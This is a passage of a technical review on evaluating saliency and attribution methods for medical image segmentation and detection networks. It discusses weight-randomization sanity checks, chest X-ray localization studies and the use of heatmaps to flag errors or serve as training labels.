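*Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* compares the two approaches. It studies a Swin UNETR that segments 16 structures in chest CT scans, with the summed logits of a predicted structure as the target scalar. To measure faithfulness, it sets 50,176 randomly chosen voxels to zero, repeats this for 100 random selections, and correlates the drop in the target scalar with the attribution of the removed voxels. The test used 32 public and 127 private scans.

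| Method | Faithfulness, public | Faithfulness, private | Seconds, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP, cubes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4,278 |
| KernelSHAP, structures | 0.16 | 0.04 | 857 |
| Input gradient | 0.38 | 0.41 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.25 | 210 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.33 | 0.31 | 209 |

The paper concludes that gradient methods are more faithful, but its test strongly favours them. KernelSHAP gives every voxel in a region the same value. If a scan consists of 64 equal cubes, a random set of 50,176 voxels takes about 784 from each cube, so the total attribution hardly varies between sets and can't predict much. Removing scattered voxels is also close to the small changes that gradients describe, while Brioso and colleagues remove whole regions, which suits Shapley values. The low figures for KernelSHAP here therefore don't contradict the high ones in their study.

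A scan of 512 voxels per side with 17 labels, including background, has about two billion attribution values. The paper therefore adds up the SmoothGrad values by structure. The importance of structure $b$ for structure $a$ is the share of $a$'s absolute attribution that falls inside $b$:

$$e_{b \to a} = \frac{\sum_{v \in b} |H_a(v)|}{\sum_v |H_a(v)|}$$

By this measure, the network segments ribs mostly from the ribs themselves, but uses the heart and lungs to find the pulmonary vein. This is anatomically plausible, but the vein is small and lies next to two large structures, so much of the attribution would fall on them even if it were spread evenly around the vein. Hoyer and colleagues corrected for this in street scenes by comparing their heatmaps with a band around each object. The aggregated shares have no such baseline. The network also appears to segment the lungs almost entirely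 from context, though context here includes voxels just outside the lung's edge.

The paper also uses the shares to flag scans on which the network behaves unusually. The scores from an anomaly detector trained on them correlated significantly with Dice for 8 of the 17 labels on the public test scans, with a coefficient of 0.61 for the lower lobe of the right lung and −0.14 for the aorta. The paper proposes using this to spot poor segmentations without an expert's outline. But most of the coefficients are positive, which would mean that the network did better on unusual scans, unless higher scores in this test mean more typical scans. In either case, the evidence is a correlation between attributions and accuracy, as it was for the false-positive filter.

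## Weight randomization tests on object detectors and encoder-decoders

Some heatmaps would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. A weight randomization test can reveal this, but the work on brain tumours, super-resolution and MS lesions described above did not include one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the test a standard procedure for image classifiers. The test is harder to interpret for networks with a spatial output, because two heatmaps for the same region can look alike for reasons unrelated to learning.

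### The procedure on classifiers

The cascading version starts with a trained network's heatmap for one image and one class. The tester randomizes the weights of the layer nearest the output and recomputes the heatmap for the same image and class. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, recomputes the heatmap, and repeats this until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Adebayo and colleagues randomized 17 blocks of layers this way. In the single-layer version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept all the others trained. This shows which layers a heatmap depends on.

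Label randomization changes the training data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small image datasets and trained new networks to get more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorized its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the explanation method doesn't reflect what the network learned about images and labels.

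Both tests need a measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, once with the signs of the heatmap values and once without, as well as a comparison of edge directions and the structural similarity index, or SSIM. SSIM compares two maps $P$ and $Q$ window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\, m_P\, m_Q + \epsilon_1}{m_P^2 + m_Q^2 + \epsilon_1} \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(P,Q) + \epsilon_2}{\mathrm{var}(P) + \mathrm{var}(Q) + \epsilon_2}$$

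Here $m$ is a map's mean in the window, "var" is its variance, "cov" is the covariance of the two maps, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small constants. The second factor is near 1 if the maps rise and fall together and near 0 if they are unrelated. It also equals 1 wherever both maps are flat, so two mostly empty heatmaps can seem very similar. For reference, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

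The plain input gradient changed clearly when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU in the backward pass, hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays and for the same network with random weights. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no network.

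With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost at once. This can happen because a heatmap of absolute values mostly shows the photograph. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 8 and 9. Trained weights of 1, −1, 2 and −1 give the products 0, 0, 16 and −9, and random weights of −2, 1, −1 and 1 give 0, 0, −8 and 9. Without signs, the two maps have a rank correlation of 0.78, because the black pixels get zero in both. With signs, the correlation is −1, and over many random draws it would average about zero.

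Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. But after they randomized Inception v3's weights, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as the maps from the two methods that failed. They don't explain the discrepancy. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth and contain large empty areas, which raise the SSIM score.

The result of a randomization test can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a classifier with a built-in explanation. The explanation appears to clearly fail by cosine similarity, which was still 0.963 with the original after every weight was randomized. But the top tenths of the image by importance in the two explanations overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10.

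### Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, so each detection has five numbers to explain: a class score and four box coordinates. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three detectors trained on COCO photographs. They used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image. They randomized a growing share of the weights, starting at the output, and computed separate heatmaps for the class score and each coordinate.

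With the trained detectors, the heatmaps for a person highlighted the hands, eyes and face, both for the class "person" and for the left edge of the bounding box. These features seem sensible for the class but odder for the left edge, which one would expect to depend mostly on the person's outline.

The researchers graded the heatmaps from fully random detectors by eye on six aspects, each worth plus or minus one point. A method gained points if the random detector's map didn't look like an edge detector's output, didn't single out the object being explained, covered more than one object, was free of artefacts, and had a new texture and a new range of values. A single favourable aspect was enough to pass and earned an extra point, so the maximum was 7. The table gives the grades that fitted most detections in 15 randomly chosen photographs.

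| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Same, smoothed | Integrated gradients | Same, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

SSD lost points because its maps still traced edges after its weights were randomized. Faster R-CNN's maps showed a checkerboard pattern after randomization. With guided backpropagation, this pattern raised the SSIM between the randomized and trained detectors' maps, even though the grid had shifted. The pattern probably comes from the architecture rather than from training, and U-Nets, which also contain pooling steps, may be prone to it.

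Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The table supports this for two detectors, on which all four methods scored the same, but on Faster R-CNN the method made a large difference. Guided backpropagation got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because, as the researchers point out, that detector has no ReLUs. The method therefore has nothing to discard and works like the plain input gradient, which had already passed on classifiers, so it was in effect a different method from the one tested on the other two detectors.

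The paper's verdicts also conflict. According to the discussion of its results, all methods pass because the maps changed in content, texture and SSIM. But according to the captions, Faster R-CNN fails, and according to the conclusion, SSD's explanations are insensitive to the weights. The lenient pass rule makes the first verdict easy to reach. A score of 1 means three favourable aspects, three unfavourable ones and the extra point. One of the favourable aspects was a new range of values, which new random weights will nearly always produce.

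Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight test and the label test, but they ran the label test only on an SSD detector trained to find marine debris in sonar images. They compared it with a copy trained on random classes and shifted boxes, and no explanation method failed. For some objects, the maps differed only in intensity and texture, so they suggest testing each class separately. Because the study relies on 15 photographs and subjective grades, it is weaker evidence for how the three detectors rank than for the claim that results from classifiers don't automatically carry over to detectors.

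### Objections to the tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the results of two tests of the same explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on the cascading randomization test, but they were clearly better than input gradients and integrated gradients at finding the patches whose blurring lowered the prediction.

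Binder and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to noise. A random heatmap has near-zero covariance with any other map, which makes the second factor of SSIM near zero too. They proved that such a map does about as well on the test as any map can, except one negatively correlated with the original. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. Löffler, Lai and colleagues ran an SSIM-based cascade on classifiers of sensor data and other time series in *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), and random heatmaps scored well there too.

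The cascade also leaves much of the network intact for most of its length. When the upper layers are random, the lower ones still detect what they learned to detect, and strongly active features still tend to dominate the output. Suppose $n_L$ activations are all at least $K$ times as large as $n_S$ others, and a unit weights all of them at random. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the probability that the small ones contribute more than the large ones is at most

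$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}} \right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6 percent. Similarly, if the trained layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful heatmap must leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized the upper layers of a VGG-16 classifier, LRP still highlighted the outline of a fish and ignored the water.

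Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolution near the output of ResNet-34, a classifier whose skip connections add a block's input to its output. Most of the signal bypassed that convolution, so the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap barely changed, which is how a faithful heatmap should behave when the scores stay so similar.

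For these reasons, they accept the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap depends on the weights, not as a way to rank methods. They also recommend keeping the signs in the comparison. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly had already shown in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the cascading randomization test when signs are included.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld raised another objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), where they argued that some methods fail because of the task rather than because they ignore the weights. If each image shows one object on an empty background, any heatmap that responds to the image at all will highlight the object. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld built images with several objects or parts of objects, so that heatmaps for a trained and a random network should highlight different places, and guided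 backpropagation then passed. Medical scans may have the same problem, since every image in a set of aligned brain scans shows a bright brain of similar shape on a black background.

Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed a cheaper test in 2024 that avoids comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives its formula, where $\xi$ is the complexity of a heatmap, measured as the entropy of its histogram of values:

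$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

If the entropy rises from 2 bits to 3, the score is 0.5. *REPEAT* (2024), which uses the test on uncertainty estimates, explains that a high positive score is desirable because the random network's map should be more disordered. A method that always returns noise no longer gets the best score, since its maps are equally complex before and after randomization. But the score depends only on the histogram of values, so if randomization moved every value to a different place, the score would be 0 even though the heatmap had changed completely.

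Layers can also be randomized in different orders, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, lists top-down and bottom-up versions. Binder and colleagues thought that the bottom-up order might be more meaningful, because it destroys the strongly active features at the start. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) gives a small example of how much the order and number of randomized layers can matter. When the test reached one layer, the heatmap's correlation with the original was 0.02 in the top-down cascade and −0.18 in the bottom-up one. Randomizing that layer alone left it at 0.92.

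### The cascade in a U-Net

The *TorchEsegeta* toolkit paper reports a cascading randomization test on three U-Net variants that segment blood vessels in 3D MRI scans of the brain. The paper compares the maps from four explanation methods by eye, expecting a map that depends on the weights to get worse as more layers are randomized.

In this set-up, however, a map can also change because the target scalar changes. *TorchEsegeta* adds up the scores of the pixels that the network currently assigns to each class. As its layers become random, the network assigns different pixels to each class, so the target region $M$ changes. A useless method that just returns the edges of the scan inside $M$ would pass the test, because its map would change at every step. A fair test has to take $M$ from the trained network's prediction and keep it fixed throughout.

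Löffler and colleagues also defined their cascade for segmentation but reported results only for classifiers. For U-Time, a one-dimensional U-Net that labels every moment of a recording, they measured only whether the heatmaps fell on the labelled segments. Grad-CAM heatmaps from the last convolutional layer did so almost perfectly, which is expected because they largely repeat the network's output.

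There seems to be no published cascade on a U-Net that fixes $M$ and reports similarity scores. Without such measurements, we can still infer the likely results from the architecture. The original U-Net has 23 convolutional layers, and the cascade randomizes the output layer first, then the 12 in the decoder, the 2 in the bottleneck and the 8 in the encoder.

For a Grad-CAM map of the bottleneck, the first 13 steps change only the channel weights $\alpha_k$, not the feature maps $A^k$. Suppose two channels have the values (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) at three positions. Trained weights of 0.5 and 0.25 give the heatmap (2.5, 0.75, 0). Random weights of 0.3 and −0.1 give (1, 0.2, 0), which ranks the positions in the same order. Reversing both signs gives (−1, −0.2, 0), which the ReLU turns into an empty map. So when the channels are active in similar places, the method can seem to fail or pass depending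 on a single random draw, and the test needs many draws. An empty map has zero entropy, so it gets the worst possible score of −1 in Hedström and colleagues' test, even though it keeps nothing from the original heatmap.

In elementwise versions such as Seg-XRes-CAM with a small window, the maps before and after randomization also resemble each other because the gradient is zero at every cell that cannot influence $M$, whatever the weights are. Both maps therefore lie around $M$, and they would still overlap somewhat after the last step, when no trained weights are left.

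Grad-CAM at the final layer would behave in the opposite way. Its heatmap there is a rescaled copy of the logits, which change as soon as the output layer is randomized, so it would probably pass the test easily even though it explains nothing. This problem didn't arise in the original tests because a classifier's output has no spatial positions for a heatmap to copy.

Input gradients reach the image by several routes. The shortest runs through the top skip connection and has five convolutions: two in the encoder, two in the decoder and the output layer. Four of them are 3 by 3, so on this route each output pixel depends on 9 by 9 input pixels, and the gradient cannot extend more than four pixels beyond $M$. The first three steps of the cascade randomize the decoder's part of this route. The two encoder layers keep their trained weights until the last two steps, so the features they respond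 to, often edges, would keep shaping the map almost to the end.

This short route matters more when the random weights are small. For a small classifier, Adebayo and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a 3-by-3 convolution with 64 channels followed by a ReLU, weights of that size shrink the gradient to roughly a sixth. The long routes pass through many more random layers than the short one, so the gradient along them could nearly vanish, leaving a map confined to the area around $M$. Binder and colleagues used a standard initialization designed to keep signals at about the same size, which would preserve the gradient along the long routes. The same method on the same U-Net could therefore get different results under two reasonable ways of drawing random weights.

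The single-layer test has its own problem, similar to the one in ResNet-34. If a U-Net outlines an organ mostly from its upper skip connections, randomizing a bottleneck layer may hardly affect the segmentation, and a faithful heatmap should then hardly change either. A U-Net's skip connections feed into further convolutions instead of being added to the output. Those convolutions stay trained when the single-layer test randomizes the bottleneck, but once the cascade has randomized the top of the decoder, the skip connections can no longer preserve the segmentation. Reporting the Dice score between the old and new segmentations beside each similarity score would show whether a stable heatmap is a fault.

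*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 study of classifiers, similarly randomized the last block of its networks. This changed the predicted disease in a third to two thirds of the images, but heatmaps from the LeGrad method kept correlations above 0.93 with the originals. Because the predictions changed so often, stable outputs cannot explain the stable heatmaps. The study also reports the correlation between heatmaps of two different images, which is a useful reference level. For a segmentation network, a better reference would be the correlation between two untrained networks' heatmaps for the same region of the same scan, because any resemblance between them cannot come from training.

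### What a pass and a fail allow one to conclude

If a heatmap changes when a network's weights are randomized, it depends on those weights. This rules out little more than methods that work like edge detectors. Random noise also passes the test, and a segmentation network's own logit map very likely does too. Researchers can also design a method to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies LRP and the product of gradient and input so that a bird's outline disappears when the weights become random, but this doesn't show that the new maps describe the trained network any better. *G-CAME* (2023) presents a method for explaining object detectors and reports that its maps were sensitive to randomizing five layers of the detector YOLOX. It infers that the method "can produce valid results", but the test supports only the claim about sensitivity.

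A fail is more informative than a pass if the network's output changed, the comparison kept the signs of any signed heatmaps, and the similarity exceeded that between heatmaps from two untrained networks. The heatmap then contains little information about the randomized weights, so it can't help anyone find a fault in them. If a bottleneck Grad-CAM map failed during the first 13 steps, this conclusion would apply only to the decoder. That would still matter to a doctor who wants to know why a network marked a tumour, because the decoder determines which of the bottleneck's features count towards the tumour label. The last step of the cascade gives the clearest result because no trained weights are left, so any remaining similarity must come from the scan, the architecture, the explanation method or the choice of $M$.

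## Saliency maps against a trained segmentation network on chest radiographs

A heatmap can depend on a network's weights and still point to the wrong part of a scan. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested chest X-ray heatmaps for both dependence on the weights and correct location. All the heatmaps came from classifiers. The study used a U-Net trained on disease outlines as a benchmark for how well a network can outline disease, but did not apply explanation methods to it.

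Readers of the results can easily confuse three questions: whether a heatmap locates the disease, whether it reflects how the network works, and whether either answer would hold for a segmentation network.

### Two classifiers and two yardsticks

Arun and colleagues used 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. The first dataset outlines each pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the second has boxes around the areas affected by pneumonia. For each disease, the group trained two standard classifiers, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, to predict only whether the disease was present.

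They trained a U-Net on the pneumothorax outlines and RetinaNet, an object detector, on the pneumonia boxes. When they converted the U-Net's output into a yes-or-no answer, the network ranked a diseased X-ray above a healthy one 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for InceptionV3. Since the two networks were about equally good at recognizing a pneumothorax, the U-Net's advantage in locating one probably comes from training on outlines.

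The eight explanation methods were the input gradient, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of each, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients, divides the image into small regions, scores each one, and joins the highest-scoring regions into larger ones.

The study judged saliency maps on four criteria: whether they locate the disease, whether they change when the network's weights are randomized, whether they are similar across two separately trained copies of a network (repeatability), and whether they are similar across two different architectures (reproducibility).

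### Finding the disease

Arun and colleagues scored how well each heatmap located disease by treating its value at each pixel as a prediction that the pixel is diseased. Precision is the share of pixels above a given cut-off that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that those pixels cover. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the share of the image inside the outline.

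Suppose an outline covers 200 of 10,000 pixels, and a heatmap's top 400 pixels include 100 of those 200. Recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.25. The map wrongly selects only 3 percent of the healthy pixels, but three quarters of what it highlights is healthy. A measure that counts correctly ignored pixels would therefore make the map look better than it is.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
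| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best saliency method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The most informative row is the third, for which Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation sets and used the result as the map for every test patient. This map doesn't depend on a network or on the patient's X-ray. On pneumothorax, only XRAI was significantly better than the average. Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did not differ significantly from it, and the other four methods were worse. On pneumonia, the average outperformed every method except XRAI.

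XRAI's scores on pneumothorax varied greatly from patient to patient, with a standard deviation of 0.240, which was larger than their mean. The scores on pneumonia were higher partly because the task was easier, since a box has a simple shape and covers more of the image than an outline would.

The group also scored heatmaps from classifiers with random weights. On pneumonia, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation located the disease about as well with random weights as with trained ones, and the two smoothed methods did better with random weights. Some of a map's localization score can therefore come from the X-ray and the explanation method alone.

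### Radiologists as the yardstick

A U-Net trained on a dataset's outlines is a demanding comparison for saliency maps because it can learn the habits of the people who drew them. A 2022 study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues, described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, compared the maps with radiologists instead. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

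Of the seven saliency methods, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 classifier generally did best. Its overlap with the reference was 24 percent lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29 percent less often than the points the radiologists marked. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76 percent. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from a map of 14 by 14 cells stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, so the human benchmark is not an upper limit. One of the two was consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

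Accurate classification did not guarantee good localization. The classifier was very good at recognizing tubes, pacemakers and other devices, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on them only 36 percent of the time.

### Is localization a fair test?

A natural objection to both studies is that saliency maps were never meant to outline disease. Arun and colleagues agree, but they ran the test because clinical researchers use the maps to locate abnormalities. They recommend that hospitals train a segmentation or detection network for that purpose instead, and the evidence for doing so is strong.

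Overlap with the outline is a much weaker measure of faithfulness. Arun and colleagues mention the chest tube, which doctors insert to drain a pneumothorax. A classifier could learn that a tube implies the disease, and a faithful heatmap would highlight the tube, much of which may lie outside the outline. The map would score low even though it revealed a shortcut that the hospital needs to know about.

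Saporta and colleagues point out that poor localization can mean that the map correctly shows a network relying on the wrong evidence, that it misrepresents a network relying on the right evidence, or that both the network and the map are at fault. The score doesn't show which is true. A good score is ambiguous too, since even the average of the experts' outlines scored fairly well.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that annotations can't measure faithfulness, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises against relying on plausibility alone. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical explanations, also classes overlap with lesions as plausibility, but proposes some credit for the surrounding anatomy, which doctors often consider too. This would broaden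 the reference, but the score would still measure agreement with what people consider relevant.

Localization and faithfulness scores diverged in an experiment on brain scans. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to name the tumour type in an MRI slice. In one version, they added a training term that rewards a Grad-CAM map for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients.

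| Measure | Standard training | With added term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores rose, but the three faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on whether the maps had improved. The differences in those results are small compared with the variation between splits, and each test compares two different networks as well as two sets of maps. Such tests are also sensitive to details like what replaces the removed pixels, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes in a study of breast MRI. The experiment therefore gives no reason to infer better faithfulness from better localization, though it doesn't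 show that faithfulness stayed the same.

For pituitary tumours, both versions were right more than 94 percent of the time, but the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour in only 7 and 13 percent of cases. Earlier research found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image, so a heatmap that misses the tumour may still accurately show what the model used.

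### Randomized weights and the pass mark

Arun and colleagues ran the cascading randomization test on InceptionV3. For each X-ray, they computed the structural similarity (SSIM) between the trained network's saliency map and the map produced after every layer's weights had been randomized. They set each method's threshold by averaging the SSIM of 50 pairs of maps from the trained network, with each pair showing two different X-rays. A method passed if randomizing the weights changed its maps more than switching to a different X-ray did.

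| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM | Pass mark | Pneumonia: SSIM | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Input gradient, smoothed | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
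| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

A method passes if its SSIM falls below the pass mark. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Several results were very close. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, and the input gradient failed by 0.011. These margins are smaller than the standard deviations, which were between 0.046 and 0.106.

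Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps of ImageNet photographs hardly changed under randomization. Much of the difference comes from the pass mark. Adebayo and colleagues used random noise as their reference, with an SSIM near zero, and by that standard an SSIM of 0.355 means that a good deal of the map survived. In this test, the randomized map only had to be no more similar to the original than two patients' maps are to each other. For guided backpropagation that SSIM is 0.359, because chest X-rays all show ribs, lungs and a heart in roughly the same places. Even so, the method reached the pass mark only at the last step of the cascade, which Arun and colleagues describe as a limitation.

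Each method has its own pass threshold, so a method can pass even if its maps changed less than those of a method that failed. On pneumothorax, Guided Grad-CAM passed with an SSIM of 0.409, while the input gradient failed with 0.250. Guided Grad-CAM's test was easier because its maps look much alike from patient to patient.

XRAI located disease best but failed the weight-randomization test on both datasets. Arun and colleagues conclude that its maps are invariant to the trained weights. But XRAI found both diseases significantly better with trained weights than with random ones, so its maps can't be entirely invariant. It probably failed because it takes the borders of its regions from the X-ray. Randomization can change which regions score highly but not where their borders lie, and shared borders raise SSIM. Much of a map's appearance therefore doesn't depend on the weights, and a doctor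 looking at the map can't tell which parts do.

A saliency method can pass a randomization test with one measure and fail with another. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, a shorter study of the pneumonia dataset, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used rank correlation and the Dice score between heatmaps and the experts' boxes. They judged the input gradient and smoothed integrated gradients insensitive to randomization, though both passed the SSIM test on the same disease. Grad-CAM was the only method whose maps degraded strongly.

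Grad-CAM's good result did not hold on other X-rays. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applies a similar set of four criteria to classifiers of arm X-rays. In a conference version of that work, Grad-CAM failed the randomization test, which only the input gradient and the two forms of integrated gradients passed, and no method met all four criteria.

### Repeatability across retrained networks

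To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 a second time and compared the two networks' maps of the same X-rays. On pneumothorax, XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643, and the smoothed input gradient was the least, with 0.176. Two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.976. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, higher than RetinaNet's 0.802. Maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 were mostly less alike than maps from the two InceptionV3 networks. XRAI again scored highest, with 0.487 on pneumothorax and 0.754 on pneumonia.

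The study compares these scores with 0.5, the midpoint of the SSIM scale, and with the scores of the U-Net or RetinaNet. The randomization test gives a more informative comparison. If SSIM values are comparable across the two tests, XRAI's pneumothorax maps from two trained networks (0.643) were barely more alike than one network's maps of two different patients (0.631), and less alike than maps from a trained network and a random one (0.814). The corresponding figures for the smoothed input gradient are 0.176, 0.314 and 0.565. XRAI did better on pneumonia, where maps from two trained networks were more alike than maps from a trained network and a random one.

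The U-Net's SSIM of 0.976 is the similarity between the outputs of two networks that had learned to reproduce the same outlines. A pneumothorax fills only a small part of an X-ray, so most of both outputs is empty, which also raises the SSIM. The score shows that segmentation is repeatable, but it doesn't measure the repeatability of explanations of a segmentation network.

Low repeatability doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, because equally accurate classifiers may rely on different cues, as the two crack-tip networks may have done. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained networks need not have the same explanation. One could test whether a difference between two maps is real by covering an area that only one of them highlights. If the difference is real, the score should fall more for that map's network than for the other.

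Unstable saliency maps are a problem for hospitals, whatever the cause. If a manufacturer retrains its network and the maps change while the diagnoses stay the same, doctors who had learned to interpret the old maps would have to learn to interpret the new ones.

### Heatmaps as warnings of error

Even a faithful map may not help a doctor notice a mistake. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both networks on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network.

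Their DenseNet-121 has the final layers that CAM requires, so its Grad-CAM maps match CAM's exact breakdown of the class score, without the negative values. The maps also passed a randomization test, in which giving the final layer new random weights reduced their average rank correlation with the original maps to 0.03. Even so, the maps located disease much less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings from Stanford, the map's brightest point fell inside the expert's outline 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists.

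Chapagai and colleagues looked for errors without knowing the right answer by measuring how strongly each map concentrates on the chest. They divided the share of the heatmap inside the chest region by the share of the image the region covers. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80 percent of the heatmap, the result is 1.6, close to the typical value for the DenseNet-121.

They then measured how often this number is higher for a correct positive finding than for a false one, where 50 percent is chance. For the DenseNet-121, the result was 48 percent at the original hospital, 49 percent at Stanford and 62 percent in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three sites, at 61 to 69 percent. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector calibrated at the original hospital made almost no difference at that hospital. It made the detector worse in Hanoi, where the relation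 between concentration and correctness had reversed.

Chapagai and colleagues point out that strong evidence for a false finding usually lies in the chest, just like evidence for a true one. Their measure is too coarse to distinguish a map over the diseased lobe from one over a healthy lobe. The more detailed saliency filter for multiple sclerosis lesions removed many false positives, but its developers did not test it at a new hospital with a different mix of errors, the setting in which the chest measure failed.

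### Saliency maps as segmentation labels

Outlining objects by hand is slow, so some researchers train segmentation networks on saliency maps instead. In this form of weakly supervised segmentation, they first train a classifier using only labels for whole images. They then use the classifier's heatmaps, usually after some refinement, as the outlines for training the segmentation network.

In the 2025 position paper *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad argue that a classifier's heatmaps weren't designed to serve as segmentation labels. A classifier may recognize a bird from its belly, in which case a faithful map highlights only the belly, but a segmentation label has to cover the whole bird. Changing the classifier or its training to produce fuller maps may improve the labels, but it also changes the reasoning that the maps were supposed to explain.

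Biases can pass from one network to the next in the same way. If a classifier recognizes boats partly by the water, its heatmap includes water. A developer inspecting the heatmap would see this bias. If the heatmap is instead used as training data, the included water is an error, and a segmentation network may learn to label water as "boat".

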